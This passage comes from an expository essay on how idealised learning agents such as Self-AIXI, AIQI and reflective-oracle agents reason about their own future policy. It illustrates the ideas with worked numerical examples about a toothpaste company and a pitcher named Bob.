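A program that obeys the oracle has the opposite difficulty, because more than one answer is consistent. Suppose the program asks whether its probability of pitching out is above one half, then pitches out if the answer is yes and throws an ordinary pitch if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes every time, no every time, or each half the time. Bob's two blocks have a similar range of answers when each defers entirely to the other. Unlike the blocks, any given oracle has only one of these patterns, so the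 program has a single probability distribution. But nothing about the program explains why the oracle has that pattern rather than another.

A fixed-point argument guarantees that at least one oracle satisfies the rules for all programs at once, including programs that ask about one another and themselves. No ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. All the agents must consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues call a critical assumption. If one oracle answered yes to the obedient program and another answered no, agents using different oracles would disagree about what the program would do.

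Reflective oracles also help with a problem in learning. Agents who learn about one another start with a class of strategies that they consider possible. If the best strategy given those beliefs is outside the class, agents who choose it are doing something that the others had ruled out. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called the property that such beliefs lack a "grain of truth". Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that has this property, consisting of all strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. It includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses of agents who learn by Bayes's rule. Wyeth and colleagues show that two such agents who repeatedly play matching pennies, and care mostly about the current round, will end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

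### Learning one's own policy

An agent that could learn its own behaviour from experience might not need an oracle to know it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard ideal of a learning agent, doesn't learn this. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs them by how well they have predicted its observations, and searches all possible plans for the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they are outside the environments they reason about. AIXI can't be part of any environment it considers, because those environments are all computable and AIXI is not.

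Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace the search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, and also a mixture of policies that it might be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) × π(a | h)

Here h is the history so far, π(a | h) is the probability that policy π takes action a, and ω(π | h) is the agent's current credence that π is its policy. After each action, it multiplies its credence in each policy by the probability that the policy gave to the action, and divides by ζ(a | h). It then chooses

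π_S(h) = the action a with the highest Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the total reward it expects if it takes a now, behaves afterwards as ζ predicts, and lives in a world that behaves as ξ predicts. Self-AIXI therefore optimises only the current step. It takes its later behaviour as something to forecast, as the toothpaste executives do when they decide whether to advertise. Wyeth and colleagues think this may also describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing what strategy they will end up following.

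The main theorem of Catt and colleagues is that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, judged by the common mixture of environments. Formally, in any environment in the class,

V*(h) − V^S(h) → 0 in expectation

where V* is the highest expected reward that any policy could get and V^S is what Self-AIXI can expect. For this to carry over to the rewards it would really get, ξ must also come to predict what would happen if AIXI took over from it. With a further assumption about the self-model, Self-AIXI learns to act optimally in any class of environments where some policy can do so, but Catt and colleagues have yet to find interesting classes that meet all the conditions. They also ran approximations of both agents. The self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

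The theorem depends on two assumptions about the agent. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers possible. Catt and colleagues suggest adding a missing policy to the class with a small weight. This works for the mixture of environments, because mixing ξ with itself leaves it unchanged. But adding Self-AIXI's policy changes ζ, the mixture of policies, which may change what Self-AIXI does, and then the added policy is no longer the one it follows. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles. Their class contains a mixture ζ that gives weight to every policy in the class, and a policy that is optimal at each step given that ζ. The policy may have to randomise when two actions are equally good, as the contrary program does.

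The second assumption limits how much worse off the agent could be after actions it doesn't take. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets it "sensible off-policy". The toothpaste company shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose the company makes the same two decisions every year, knows the true probabilities and is never biased, but considers two policies possible. It never advertises under either policy, but if it did, it would increase production under the first and hold production under the second. It gives the first policy a credence of 0.6. By the printed formula, it expects 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 23 = 11.6 from advertising and 15 from neither advertising nor increasing production, so it doesn't advertise.

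If the company ever did advertise, it would choose to hold production and earn 23. So the second policy is its true policy, and the company already gives it a credence of 0.4. But as long as the company never advertises, both policies predict its behaviour perfectly, and its credences never change. It loses 8 a year forever because it wrongly doubts that it would hold production after advertising. Unlike Dean, it makes no mistakes about what it actually does. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their assumption is true of Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments. But the company's environment is quite ordinary, and its losses come from its beliefs about its own policy. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has yet proved the assumption for any combination of policies and environments.

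Wyeth and colleagues also find a flaw in the printed formula for Q, which they think Catt and colleagues didn't intend. The formula weights the policies by the agent's credences before it acts, although the act is evidence about which policy the agent is following. This can change the decision. Suppose a company has a credence of 0.3 that it is rash, meaning it advertises with probability 0.9 and then increases production, and a credence of 0.7 that it is careful, meaning it advertises with probability 0.3 and then holds. By the printed formula, advertising is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 23 = 17.3, which is better than 15. But if the company advertises, its credence that it is rash should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or about 0.56, which makes advertising worth only 12.3. Wyeth and colleagues describe the printed version as a kind of one-step causal decision theory and the intended version as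 evidential.

### Exploring, and predicting whole universes

The company that never advertises could correct its mistake with a single experiment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent called AIQI that does experiment. AIQI has no separate model of the world and predicts its own future rewards directly. At each step it calculates its predicted average return for each action. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it explores.

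Exploration would eventually lead the company to advertise and find out that it then holds production. But exploration is also a lapse the agent has built into itself, and like the aware Bob, the agent must allow for lapses when it predicts its returns. Its optimality result again requires a grain of truth, meaning that the possibilities the agent considers must include the true distribution of its returns under its own policy. That distribution depends on how the agent predicts its returns.

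In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues drop the separation between policy and environment. Their agent has one mixture over universes, each of which includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. Each universe is a program that may use random numbers and an oracle, and each has a prior weight, for instance one that favours short programs. To predict what comes next, the agent conditions the mixture on everything that has happened so far. The main convergence result is that its predictions become perfect over time in any universe that one of these programs generates.

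In such a mixture, an agent's action can be evidence about things that the action doesn't cause. Suppose the agent plays the game in which each player can pay 1 to give the other 3. It assigns probability 0.8 to universes where the other player runs the same program and makes the same choice, and 0.2 to universes where the other cooperates half the time regardless. If it considers its own two choices equally likely in both kinds of universe, the other player will cooperate with probability 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.1 if it doesn't. An agent that chooses by these conditional probabilities expects 1.7 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting, so it cooperates. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's.

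This kind of convergence concerns what actually happens, so it doesn't by itself correct beliefs about actions the agent never takes. The toothpaste company's predictions were also perfect, yet they left its beliefs about such actions uncorrected.

### Policy or procedure

In all of these learning theories, the agent is uncertain about its policy, meaning what it does after each history, whereas Bob is uncertain about his procedure, meaning how his calls come about. Different procedures can produce the same policy. If Bob pitches out 20 percent of the time, he may never lapse, may lapse one time in ten, or may lapse one time in five and never plan a pitch-out. A mixture that learns only from his calls can't distinguish these cases.

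The difference matters when the situation changes. If Alice's runner is injured and she always stays put, Bob will want to stop pitching out. Depending on his procedure, his pitch-out rate will then fall to 0, to 0.1 or not at all. A mixture of policies represents these procedures as three policies that agree on everything so far but differ in a situation that hasn't come up. Bob could learn more if he also kept a record of his plans. Suppose he thinks lapse rates of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, then plans ten ordinary pitches and calls a pitch-out on three of them. His credence in the higher rate should rise to about 0.82.

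Self-AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected value, so it never lapses in this way, even though its mixture may include policies that do. The convergence proof relies on Self-AIXI always taking that action to show that each choice is at least as good as what the self-model predicted. Bob can work out the best call and still not make it, so the proof doesn't apply to him.
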